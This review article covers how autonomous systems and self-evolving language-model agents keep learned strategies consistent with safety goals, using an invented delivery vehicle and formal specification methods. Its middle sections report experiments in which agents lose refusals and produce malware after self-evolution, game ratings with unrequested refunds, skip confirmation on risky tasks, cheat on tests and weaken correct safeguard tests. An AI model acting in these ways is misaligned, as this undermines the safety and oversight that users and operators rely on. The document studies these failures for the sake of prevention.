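# Keeping What an Autonomous System Learns Consistent with Its Existing Strategies and Safety Goals

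## What the system learns and what it must stay consistent with

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues goals in a changing environment with little or no human help. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars and software agents built on language models. Many of these systems keep learning after they are deployed. A robot may encounter a kind of machine that its designers never listed, or find a quicker route across a building and remember it for the next day. Such additions make the system more useful, but any of them can contradict a strategy the system already relies on or a safety rule its designers wrote. Work on preventing these contradictions draws on robotics, software verification, machine learning and AI safety.

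A *safety goal* is an explicitly stated condition that the system must satisfy whatever task it is doing. A *strategy* is a reusable way of acting in a class of situations. It may be a plan, a rule, a program or a written note, or it may exist only in the weights of a neural network. A system's *strategy library* is the set of strategies it holds and may use. A *learned change* is any update from experience that persists and alters later behaviour.

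Designers cannot list in advance everything an autonomous system will meet. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019), a paper on engineering such systems, points out that developers control little of the environment, that new objects and events keep appearing, and that the number of possible combinations of conditions grows exponentially. Engineers also cannot count on a tested response staying the same. According to *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), a learning machine that meets the same situation twice, with the same goals, is likely to act differently the second time because it may have learned new ways to operate in the meantime.

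### From sensor data to action

Harel and colleagues divide autonomous behaviour into five functions. Perception takes in sensor readings and messages and extracts the relevant information. Reflection uses that information to build and update a model of the surroundings. Goal management picks which of the system's goals matter in the model's current state, and planning computes a course of action to achieve them. Self-adaptation uses learning and reasoning over time to adjust the goals and how the system manages and plans for them.

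The earlier *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) describes how these functions all draw on a common store, the Knowledge Repository. Designers fill part of it before deployment with maps, a list of goals, and the types of object and agent the system may meet; the system adds the rest while running. Perception assigns each thing it senses to a type. Reflection can follow a change in the structure of the surroundings only if the change matches a stored pattern. Goal management ranks critical goals, which must never fail, above best-effort ones such as saving energy.

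For planning, Sifakis models the agent's surroundings as a graph of states. The agent controls some of the moves between states but not others, such as a person stepping out of a doorway. A sound plan is a part of this graph that contains no bad states, that uncontrolled moves cannot leave, and in which the agent can reach the target through its own moves. Realistic graphs are too large to search in full, so planners look a limited number of steps ahead and use precomputed plan skeletons. With any search method, the guarantees cover only what the graph contains. If a bad state is mislabeled, the planner can return a plan that meets every requirement but still leads to that state.

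Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, regroups the functions into three modules around a knowledge base, and perception remains one of them. A reactive module predicts how the surroundings may evolve, selects goals, makes a plan, carries out its first action and then starts again from fresh observations. A proactive module monitors the system's battery and sensors and checks whether its knowledge is out of date, as when a car navigates by a map several years old. New concepts and relationships improve the agent's understanding of situations, while new competencies and goals enrich its decisions. The agent must keep all this knowledge consistent as it grows. Sifakis considers this the most difficult kind of adaptation, because the system has to recognise gaps in its knowledge.

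The 2026 paper also separates invariant goals, which the agent must respect at every moment, from transient goals, which it reaches and then sets aside. Safety goals are invariant. Norms, such as traffic rules, prohibit actions without physically preventing them, and in Sifakis's scheme an agent may break a norm when it gives another goal priority. Whether an agent may break a rule therefore depends on how designers classify it. For example, an urgent delivery can outweigh a ban on blocking fire exits if the ban is entered as a norm with a penalty attached, but not if it is entered as an invariant goal.

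### A delivery vehicle

Harel and colleagues illustrate their terms with a vehicle that makes deliveries on a factory floor. The variant below, including its figures, is invented. The vehicle normally travels at 1.2 m/s, mostly along a main corridor 2 m wide. Its designers gave it three safety goals and two strategies, and after some months of work it has learned three things.

| Kind | Short name | Content |
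|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | Distance goal | Never pass within 1 m of a person at more than 0.5 m/s |
| Safety goal | Exit goal | Never stand in front of a fire exit |
| Safety goal | Stop goal | Always halt after a stop signal |
| Stored strategy | Shortest corridor | Take the shortest corridor to the destination |
| Stored strategy | Reroute | After 30 seconds of blockage, choose another route |
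| Learned object | Cart rider | A person riding a powered cart |
| Learned situation | Shift change | Crowded corridors while one shift replaces another |
| Learned strategy | Alcove wait | Wait in an alcove until the crowd thins (the alcove is a fire exit) |

### How one learned item feeds the next

At first the vehicle has a type for people on foot and a type for powered carts, but none for a person on a cart, so perception classifies a rider as a cart. Since the distance goal covers only people, the planner applies no speed limit, and the vehicle passes riders at 1.2 m/s with about half a metre of clearance. Each pass breaks the distance goal, but the vehicle's log shows no breach. Once the vehicle has learned the new type and its link to "person", the goal covers riders too, with no change to its wording.

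The shift change is a different sort of novelty, because every person and cart in it may be familiar. A *situation* is a configuration of objects and conditions that the system recognises and that determines which strategies apply. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) makes a similar division in its hierarchy of novelties. The lower levels concern single entities: new objects, new agents (entities with a will of their own) and new actions. The higher levels concern relations and interactions among several entities. The cart rider would count as a new agent in that hierarchy, but here "object" covers agents too. The crowd's novelty lies in its relations and interactions: how many people there are, how close together they are, and which way they are moving.

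The vehicle can recognise the crowd only if it has already recognised the riders as people. If it still took them for carts, it would register ordinary traffic and carry on as usual. Once it counts the riders as people, neither of its stored strategies works well. The shortest corridor is full, so the vehicle crawls and then stops. After 30 seconds it reroutes, but the side corridors are full too. It then finds a better plan, which is to pull into an alcove, wait for the crowd to thin, and continue. The vehicle's map shows the alcove as an empty recess, and nothing in its model connects the alcove with the exit goal, so the plan contains no bad state. The parts arrive sooner than before, and the vehicle stores the plan as a strategy.

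This is a learned change because the system stores the strategy. Sifakis favours agents that construct a new plan for the current situation, and contrasts them with belief-desire-intention agents, an older family of designs in which many implementations select from a library of predefined plans. A learned strategy falls somewhere between the two, because the system makes it for one occasion and will use it on others. Any error in the model at the time of planning becomes part of the stored strategy. If someone later corrects the map, the alcove wait stays in the library unless the system can trace which strategies relied on the old entry.

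Experiments in simulated worlds show the first and last links of this chain, a new object and the new routine it leads to. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) presents a framework for agents that must recover when their environment changes. In one scenario, an agent that needs rubber can no longer get it from ordinary trees, and a new kind of tree appears. In the harder version, the agent also gains a new action, placing a tap. It has to learn to place the tap in front of the new tree, stand in front of the tap and then extract the rubber. The framework also copes with a novel scenario that contains no new entity, so a strategy can change without a new object.

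An autonomous system usually builds new strategies from existing ones. Dusparic and Cardozo (2021), in *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, warn that learning from scratch at run time could harm performance. They describe systems that first represent the unfamiliar situation and then build a response from stored behaviour, either by combining existing adaptations or by fine-tuning the closest match. Combining adaptations creates conflicts that the system has to manage. With either method, a flaw in the stored behaviour can carry over into the new response.

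### Two demands, and how they come apart

A new strategy is consistent with the strategy library if, whenever it and a stored strategy both apply, the system can follow both without one undoing the other, or has a set rule for which takes priority. It is consistent with the safety goals if following it violates none of them in any situation where the system may use it. A strategy can meet either condition without meeting the other.

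Suppose the vehicle waits in the alcove for at most 25 seconds and then continues along the shortest corridor. The reroute strategy never applies and the route stays the same, so a comparison with the library finds no conflict, even though the vehicle has been standing in front of a fire exit.

Suppose the vehicle is instead meant to wait in a marked bay with no door behind it until the crowd has gone, say six minutes. All three safety goals hold, provided the vehicle slows near people and halts on request. But after 30 seconds, the reroute strategy requires it to leave the bay. It pulls out, finds every corridor full, and goes back in to wait. It may repeat this for the whole shift change without making any deliveries, though it endangers nobody.

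In such a clash, the stored strategy may be at fault, even after months of service. At the vehicle's normal speed, the shortest-corridor strategy broke the distance goal every time a rider came the other way, even before the vehicle had learned anything. The learned object only revealed the fault. A check that rejects whatever contradicts the library would keep this strategy and reject a safer one, such as waiting in the bay.

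Language-model agents face the same difficulty with their libraries of skills, which are stored instructions for kinds of task. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Skill-V* that these libraries mostly grow, because agents add a skill after a failure but rarely re-examine old ones. A stored skill's boundary may be too broad, allowing behaviour that does not work, or too narrow, excluding a valid strategy. Their system gives each skill an *applicability condition*, which states when the agent may use it, and a description of the observable behaviour to expect when the agent follows it. Results can then count as evidence against old skills as well as new ones. The vehicle might need only a small repair, such as keeping the shortest-corridor strategy except during shift change and slowing down for riders at all times.

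Results are limited evidence, though. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, the outcome of a whole task does not establish which skill caused it. Success is also a poor guide to safety. The alcove wait gets the parts delivered, and if deliveries were the only feedback, each one would count in favor of using it again. If a new strategy conflicts with a stored one, both should therefore be examined, but a conflict with a safety goal is enough to reject the new strategy.

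This assumes that the safety goals are compatible. If a worker gives the stop signal while the vehicle is crossing in front of a fire exit, the stop goal requires it to halt and the exit goal forbids it to stand there. No strategy can satisfy both, so the designers have to rank the goals or reword one. This may be hard. Harel and colleagues doubt that the people responsible for a delivery vehicle can prescribe in advance what it should do when human and business risks are both high. Stop signals will also come at awkward moments, as in their case of a worker who has just dropped a contact lens that the vehicle cannot see.

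### When the system changes itself

A *self-modification* is a learned change that the system itself proposes or makes to its strategies, code, weights, goals or checks. The vehicle made one when it stored the alcove wait on its own initiative. If engineers had instead collected the vehicle's logs, retrained its planner overnight and installed the result, that would have been a learned change but not a self-modification.

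*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process into steps. The agent acts and receives feedback. A proposal mechanism uses the record of what happened to generate candidate updates, and a selection policy picks one or none of them, using an estimate of usefulness and a separate condition for authorisation. An update operator then commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the chosen candidate. The *admission check* is the procedure that decides whether a learned change may persist. Chen and colleagues insist on keeping usefulness and authorisation separate because local success, as with the alcove wait, shows that an update is useful but does not authorise its wider reuse.

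Goals need particular care. In Sifakis's 2018 architecture, the self-adaptation module may direct the goal manager to add or remove a goal, in response to an exceptional event or at another agent's request. Such a module could resolve the conflict over the alcove by dropping the exit goal. Dusparic and Cardozo suggest that a goal's specification can include whether the system may modify it, and that a system unable to reach a goal can propose a substitute to a human.

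In a language-model agent, the library is often a set of files. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder of instructions and scripts. The agent loads only each skill's name and description at the start and reads the rest if the task seems to call for it, so a line or two of prose serves as the applicability condition. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) reports that staff kept seeing the company's model, Claude, write the same slide-formatting script, so they asked it to save the script as a tool for itself. Other agents build their libraries with less prompting. *SimSkill* (Bie, 2026) presents an agent that sets itself tasks in a traffic simulator, checks its solutions and keeps what it learns as memories of episodes, procedures and facts, while the underlying model stays the same. This raised verified task completion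 by up to 25 percentage points, though not every model benefited. These agents can have the same problem as the vehicle. An agent might find that a shared folder is handy for passing files between programs, save that as a skill, and months later put a confidential file there. The habit was harmless where the agent learned it, and the skill's description may not mention confidentiality. Comparing such a skill with the rest of the library is also harder than comparing two routes through a factory, because the stored skills are largely free prose and some of the agent's strategies exist only in the model's weights.

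## How learned strategies come to break older ones or safety goals

The alcove wait breaks the delivery vehicle's exit goal every time the vehicle uses it, so anyone who knows about the fire exit can recognise the fault. Other harmful changes are harder to spot because they work well where the system learned them and cause trouble later, in another situation or in combination with another change. The table below sorts these changes by cause, with invented examples from the same vehicle.

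| Cause | Example | Sign in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation of a goal | The vehicle waits in front of a fire exit | A safety goal fails on every use, including the first |
| Repair that spoils another case | After passing a cart rider too fast, the vehicle slows down for every cart and then crawls past rows of parked ones | The repaired case succeeds and an older one starts to fail |
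| Sound lesson used beyond its scope | The vehicle learned to wait in a marked bay until a shift change ends, and does the same during an evacuation | The strategy still works where the system learned it but fails elsewhere |
| Pursuit of a signal that only correlated with success | Workers press a button to confirm a delivery, and the vehicle learns that they press it sooner if it blocks their way | The score holds or rises while the outcome it stood for gets worse |
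| Harmless changes that add up | One strategy leaves pallets along the left wall, another has the vehicle wait along the right wall, and together they block the corridor | Each change passes its own check, and harm appears only when several are active |

The crawl past parked carts is a *regression*, a loss of previously correct or safe behaviour that a learned change causes. To find the cause of a failure, an engineer can first rerun the strategy in the situation where the system learned it. If the strategy breaks a safety goal there, it was wrong from the start. If it does well, the engineer can compare its score with the outcome the score is meant to measure, try the strategy in other situations, and remove other recent changes one at a time. If removing any one of several changes ends the harm, those changes caused it together.

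*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys research in which several of these signs appear. In some systems, the scores used to accept updates rose while externally measured correctness fell. In others, the agent had more trouble retrieving the right skill as skills accumulated, and it performed worse.

### Misevolution along four routes

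*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest set of experiments on this problem. It introduced the term *misevolution* for self-evolution that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful outcomes. It describes four parts of an agent that can change: the weights of its language model, its memory, its tools, and its workflow, which is the arrangement of steps it uses to handle a task. Designers aim for updates that make the agent as useful as possible over many tasks. If their measure of usefulness doesn't cover safety, it doesn't favour updates that preserve a refusal or a safeguard.

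To study changes to model weights, the team tested four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, before and after Absolute-Zero training, in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. On RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious software, the smaller coding model refused 31.3% of requests before training and 0.6% after. The team also tested SEAgent, an agent that learns to operate a computer. It completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of 140 test tasks before training and 55.3% after. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell in the CAPTCHA category.

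Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the coding problems that Absolute-Zero had generated. Even so, the smaller coding model's rate of safe responses on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 63.5% after the original reinforcement learning. When they instead trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions, the rate fell to 52.25%. Using harmless data therefore did not prevent the loss of safety, and the size of the loss depended on the type of training. Forgetting in neural networks may partly explain the loss.

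The first memory experiment did not change the model's weights. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on 50 software-repair problems and distilled strategies from its attempts. With these strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of RedCode-Gen requests, down from 99.4%, and successfully produced malicious code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%. The remaining 25% of its responses counted as neither. Its success rate on the repair problems rose from 46% to 60%, so the new memory would have passed a check that measured only usefulness.

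In another experiment, a customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the team tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until about round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before that, according to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then came to associate refunds with high ratings, which were only correlated with good service, and offered refunds to customers who had not asked for them.

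To test more models, the team wrote misleading memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one case, an agent answered a question about the exchange policy by issuing a refund. In one run, GPT-5 acted unsafely in 14 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39, while none of the seven models did so without the memories. These figures measure how models react to a misleading record, not how often an agent would build one up. The ratings in the simulated conversations were artificial too. The paper prints only one rater's prompt, for a sales conversation, and it tells the rater to give high marks only if the agent lies about the product.

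The team tested tool reuse by giving agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair led the agent to write a tool, and the second invited it to reuse that tool where security mattered. For example, an agent might write a tool for unpacking archives and then use it on an archive whose file paths could overwrite system files. Across eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. The causes included flawed tools and sound tools used without the necessary checks. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data and then used it on medical records, leaving in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. The experiment had no comparison group that wrote new code for the second task, so it shows that unsafe reuse is common but not that reuse increased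 the risk.

The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better arrangements of steps. Over 20 rounds, it raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-72B agent on a set of coding problems from 81.6% to 93.3%. The agent's refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and its rate of successful malicious output rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow made three attempts at each task and then selected one. This looked safe, but the selection step sometimes chose working malware over a harmless imitation because the malware was more detailed.

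A workflow can lose most of its refusals without any change in the model's own tendency to refuse. If each of the three attempts refused independently 36.3% of the time, and the choosing step took any answer over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did, which is 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. This is close to the observed 5.6%, but the match may be partly luck, because real attempts by the same model are not independent.

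Simple remedies recovered only part of the loss. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9% without it doing worse on the repair problems. Adding a safety reminder to the choosing step raised the workflow's refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

### Sound lessons in the wrong place

Chen and colleagues argue that legitimate information becomes unsafe when an agent keeps it longer, gives it more authority or applies it more widely than the original conditions justified. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested this directly on six much newer models, including GPT-5.6 and several versions of Claude. Each agent first completed a harmless, scripted task. The researchers then started a fresh session with either the full transcript of that task or a note the agent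 had written about it, and compared the agent's behaviour with its behaviour in a session without memory.

In one test, agents did small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and users told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents then faced high-stakes tasks, such as changing a payment system, where investigating first would have revealed a reason to check before acting. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in fewer than 1% of episodes. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of episodes, depending on the set of tasks, and Opus in 35% to 58%. Agents that had learned to skip confirmation in coding tasks also skipped it in everyday errands.

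The comparison between notes and transcripts separates two errors. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the original interaction justifies the lesson, and sc(m) the situations that the memory's wording covers. An agent makes a writing error if its note covers situations outside sc(H), as when "no need to check with me", said during a clean-up, becomes a general rule against asking. It makes a reading error if it acts on a memory in a situation outside sc(m). A transcript adds nothing to the original interaction, so any harm it leads to comes from reading errors. An agent that exactly followed the note "during this clean-up, act at once" would do no harm elsewhere. If the note left out "during this clean-up", which is the strategy's applicability condition, the same agent would do harm in every later situation that called for a check.

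Both errors occurred. Transcripts alone raised the rate of unsafe action for these two models to between 10% and 60%, and notes usually raised it further. Liang and colleagues found that 93.0% of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction, but a note's breadth did not reliably predict unsafe behaviour, so reading the notes is not enough to find the dangerous ones.

Some of the lessons were meant to fix a problem. When users described being hurt by uncritical feedback, the agents noted that they should be stricter. Opus 4.7 then reported nonexistent flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. In another experiment, agents correctly updated old software tests that no longer matched a deliberate change in the program. Their notes later led them to weaken correct tests that had caught a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave administrator rights to an unknown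 role.

Newer and stronger models were not consistently safer. A model that resists one misplaced lesson may still apply another where it doesn't belong. On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass the tests only by violating the written specification, notes from the software-test repairs raised the cheating rate of Opus 4.8 from 29% to 74% but barely affected Fable 5. Yet after the notes about strictness, Fable 5 wrongly criticised 53.9% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without them.

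An agent can also apply a lesson too broadly because it has practised mostly on easy cases. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had agents solve mathematics problems either directly, which deducted 0.2 units from their reward, or with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore increased the expected reward only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 on a hard one. An agent that learned to skip the tool on easy problems, where that was usually the better choice, could lose reward by also skipping it on hard ones.

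The researchers first trained a version of the small Qwen3-4B model to use the tool. As its history of easy problems grew, its tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2% and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%. Without the extra training, the model's accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%, so the trained version ended up less accurate than the original. Han and colleagues call this an alignment tipping process, in which immediate feedback comes to outweigh the behaviour that training instilled.

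Feedback can also push an agent back towards its training. In another of their experiments, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude, which paid off only if enough of them joined in. Some versions of the agents had been trained against collusion. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes encouraged the others and collusion spread. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion often fell to almost nothing by the third round.

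### Learning, longer prompts or the choice of test

Adding memory to a prompt also makes it longer, and models can behave differently with long prompts whatever they contain. Prompt length could therefore have contributed to the drop in the coding agent's refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4%. The agent's system prompt was a single sentence before it built its memory. Afterwards, the prompt contained the memories and an instruction to use strategies from earlier successful tasks, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these changes. Shao and colleagues' other results suggest that the set-up matters. Before any learning, the same Qwen2.5-72B model refused 36.3% of RedCode-Gen requests in the workflow experiment and 46.3% in a comparable memory experiment. This ten-point difference is much smaller than the coding agent's 45-point drop, but it shows why a control is necessary. Prompt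 length cannot explain the Absolute-Zero results, because those models' weights changed and they answered the same prompts before and after.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, included such a control. They let agents gather experience from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. With stored experience, all seven models carried out more harmful tasks on all three test sets. GPT-4o, for example, went from carrying out 37 of 100 harmful browser tasks to 50, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17 to 23. The experiences were ordinary advice, such as finding an object before trying to use it, which is just as useful for harmful tasks such as pouring water on an alarm clock and switching it on.

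The effects of harmless experiences also accumulated. Agents that retrieved seven or nine harmless experiences for each household task behaved less safely than agents that retrieved one or three. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, the rate at which Qwen3-32B carried out harmful web tasks rose from about 52% to just over 55%, a much slower change than the customer-service agent's sudden collapse.

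To test the effect of length, Zhao and colleagues replaced the experiences with the same length of extra system instructions. This control used agents that gathered experience as they worked, so its figures differ slightly from those above.

| Model and test | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, browser | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, browser | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
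| GPT-4o, household | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, household | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |

Length alone therefore explains little of the increase. The control was not neutral, though, because the longer instructions contained extra clarifications and constraints that may have made the agents more careful. That could be why Claude carried out fewer harmful household tasks with them than with no addition. Prompt length also cannot explain why, in experiments by Liang and colleagues, notes from users who wanted kindness made agents too lenient while notes from users who wanted rigour made them too harsh.

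The choice of test matters more. Absolute-Zero's smaller coding model lost 7 points on HarmBench and more than 30 on RedCode-Gen. The HarmBench score counts safe responses, while the RedCode-Gen score counts only refusals. The RedCode-Gen requests also resemble the coding tasks the model had practised, so a habit of completing such tasks may carry over most easily to those requests. A large drop on RedCode-Gen does not imply an equally large drop on other tests.

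Some apparent losses of safety are gains in ability. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some of them, the earlier response counted as safe because the model had failed to produce a plan in a usable format, rather than because it had refused, and the experience fixed the format. This accounted for 38.9% of the safe-to-unsafe changes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the household tasks, but no more than 17.4% for any model on the browser tasks.

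*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest contrary result. It tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods, all using the MiniMax-M2.7 model. The main experiment deliberately exposed the agents to malicious tasks, while a control replaced these with harmless ones. In a new session of ordinary tasks, the control agents caused harm in 1.5% of cases on average, compared with 13.1% after malicious exposure. However, in a separate run of two combinations, the rate without malicious tasks was 16.0%.

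This result does not contradict that of Zhao and colleagues, because Mao and colleagues ended their tests with harmless requests, whereas Zhao and colleagues ended theirs with harmful ones that the agents should have refused. In the payment tests by Liang and colleagues, the requests looked ordinary but contained a hidden reason to stop and ask. Harmless practice seems to do the most damage when an agent should refuse or stop to ask.

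A stronger experiment would keep the prompt's length and wording fixed and vary only the memory's content. One group of agents would receive the strategies they had learned, a second strategies of the same length and style from an unrelated job, and a third the learned strategies with their original conditions restored. The test would need both harmful and harmless requests, some close to the practised tasks and some far from them. Without the harmless requests, an agent could score well by refusing everything. When Zhao and colleagues added records of refusals to GPT-4o's memory, the model carried out fewer harmful web tasks but also completed fewer harmless ones.

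## Writing safety goals and strategies in a form that can be checked

A person who sees the delivery vehicle waiting in the alcove can tell that it is blocking a fire exit. For a program to check this, designers must define which patches of floor count as "in front of" the exit and how slowly a vehicle must be moving to count as standing. Until they do, no program can test a learned change against the exit goal, and two engineers may disagree about whether a change breaks it.

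### From a sentence to a formula

Filling in a fixed sentence pattern forces designers to supply these details. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) provides a pattern with fields for when a requirement applies, which component is responsible, what it must do and how soon. The tool translates the completed sentence into logic. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used it on 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress. One requirement called for corrective action "in a timely manner", which the team changed to "within 30 seconds" with advice from an expert who had run dressing experiments. Some sentences contained several requirements and others duplicated each other, so the team produced 117 distinct formal requirements. Clarifying unclear wording took about ten hours of discussion with the expert.

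A formal version of a requirement can also lose part of its meaning. One sentence required the robot to listen for speech while giving audio feedback, and another required it to stop the feedback when the user spoke. Both became the same formula, which only requires the robot to stop once it has detected speech, so a robot that could not hear the user over its own feedback would satisfy it.

The formulas are in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about how things change over time. *ACoRe* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) defines its most common form, in which a formula is true or false of a trace, an endless sequence of states. In each state, a simple statement such as "the vehicle is still" is true or false. Symbols combine these statements into formulas, and tools such as FRET add time limits.

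| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬p | p is false |
| p ∧ q | p and q are both true |
| p → q | if p is true, so is q |
| ○p | p is true in the next state |
| □p | p is true now and in every later state |
| ◇p | p is true now or in some later state |
| □≤2 p | p is true throughout the next two seconds |
| ◇≤2 p | p is true at some point in the next two seconds |

Two patterns cover many safety goals. An *invariance property*, □¬p, requires that p never happens. A *response property*, □(p → ◇q), requires that a trigger p is always eventually followed by a response q. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) illustrates both with two rovers and a lander exploring a planet. The invariance property is that the nearer rover must never deliver samples while the lander is transmitting to Earth. The response property is that whenever the other rover makes a delivery, the lander must eventually receive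 something.

The delivery vehicle's goals fit the same patterns:

| Goal | Formula | Meaning of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance goal | □¬(near ∧ fast) | near: a person is within 1 m; fast: speed is above 0.5 m/s |
| Exit goal | □¬(exit ∧ still) | exit: the vehicle overlaps the area in front of a fire exit; still: speed is zero |
| Stop goal | □(stop → ◇≤2 still) | stop: someone gives a stop signal |

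The original sentence, "always halt after a stop signal", did not include the two-second limit. Without a limit, a vehicle that halted a week later would satisfy the goal, and no one could prove a breach from a log, because the vehicle might still halt after the log ends.

The distance formula also leaves "for every person" implicit. This form of temporal logic cannot refer to individuals, so the term "near" has to cover everyone around the vehicle. First-order temporal logic can refer to individuals, but *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) notes that FRET does not support it. With ∀x for "for every x", the goal would read □∀x (person(x) ∧ distance(x) < 1 m → speed ≤ 0.5 m/s). Both versions depend on perception, so neither protects a cart rider if the vehicle mistakes the rider for a cart.

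### Goals to maintain, achieve and optimise

Requirements engineering is the work of establishing what a system should do. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001), van Lamsweerde's survey of the field, sorts goals by the behaviour they call for. An achieve goal requires a condition to become true at some point. Maintain and avoid goals restrict every future state, as the distance and exit goals do. The stop goal combines both kinds because it is a permanent rule under which each signal creates a new condition to achieve.

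A system needs both kinds of goal. As Sifakis points out, goals that must always hold prevent bad outcomes but do not ensure progress. A vehicle that never left its depot would satisfy all three safety goals. An achieve goal, such as □(order → ◇delivered), rules this out. A check that covered only the safety goals would accept a learned change that kept the vehicle from moving.

Optimise goals favour some behaviours over others and concern soft goals, such as fast delivery, which a system can meet only to a degree. Van Lamsweerde recommends using soft goals to compare alternatives. For learned strategies, this suggests discarding any that break a safety goal and comparing delivery times only among the rest. If a check combined safety and delivery time into a single score, enough saved time could make up for a blocked exit.

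A numerical threshold can make a matter of degree testable, but the number needs to be chosen carefully. For the dressing robot, Chakraborty and colleagues translated "a high level of accuracy" in detecting potential collisions as a probability of at least 0.9, so a robot that missed one in ten potential collisions would meet the requirement.

### Contracts for strategies

Strategies need precise statements too. A *contract* gives a strategy's precondition, which must hold before it runs, and its postcondition, which it must then ensure. The applicability condition, which states when the system may use the strategy, can be narrower than the precondition. For example, a marked bay might be free during an evacuation, so the vehicle could still wait there, and a rule against doing so belongs in the applicability condition.

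Van Lamsweerde's *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* links each condition on an operation to the goal it serves. In one example, a train may open its doors only if its speed is zero, which serves the goal of keeping doors closed while the train moves, and only if it is at a platform, which serves the goal of safe entry and exit. A trigger condition requires the doors to open as soon as the train has stopped, to avoid delaying passengers. Designers must check that whenever a trigger requires an operation, all the operation's preconditions hold. Taken literally, the example fails this check when a train stops between stations, because the trigger requires the doors to open and the platform condition forbids it, so the trigger should cover only stops at platforms.

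A contract alone is not enough for later checks. Engineers also need to know where a strategy came from and what it relies on. A record for waiting in the bay might look like this:

| Part of the record | Invented entry | Use in later checks |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability condition | Shift change under way, no alarm | Finding strategies that could apply at the same time |
| Precondition | Bay free, no exit beside it on the map | Deciding whether the strategy can start |
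| Postcondition | Back on the route within 8 minutes | Recognising a failed run |
| Scope | Learned in the east corridor on weekdays | Identifying untested uses |
| Evidence | Logs of 14 runs, 13 of them successful | Repeating the same cases after a change |
| Version | 2 (version 1 had no alarm condition) | Comparing or restoring earlier wording |
| Dependencies | Map version 31, cart-rider type, exit goal | Finding the strategy when one of these changes |

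Scope and applicability condition are separate entries because a system may use a strategy more widely than its evidence supports. The notes that language-model agents wrote in the experiments by Liang and colleagues had this fault, and recording both entries would expose it. Engineers could use the list of dependencies to trace a strategy such as the alcove wait back to a faulty map entry.

Some tools already produce parts of such a record. According to *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?* (2022), FRET can turn requirements into contracts that another program checks during simulation, and can link a detailed requirement to the broader one it came from. A strategy that exists only in a network's weights has no text to attach a contract to, so engineers would have to attach the record to the update that produced the strategy.

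### Checking the goals against each other

If the goals contradict each other, every strategy will fail, and the strategies will seem to be at fault. Designers should therefore check the goals for contradictions first.

The weakest test is *satisfiability*, which checks whether at least one trace satisfies all the goals. The vehicle's three goals pass easily, for example on a trace where the vehicle drives around an empty factory and nobody gives a stop signal. The test is weak because the goals only have to be achievable under one possible behavior of the environment.

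*Realizability* is more demanding because it requires a strategy that meets the goals whatever the environment does. If a person steps out of a doorway 0.8 m from the vehicle while it is travelling at 1.2 m/s, the distance goal is broken before the vehicle can brake. The goal is still realizable, because a vehicle that never exceeded 0.5 m/s would always satisfy it, but its deliveries would be slow.

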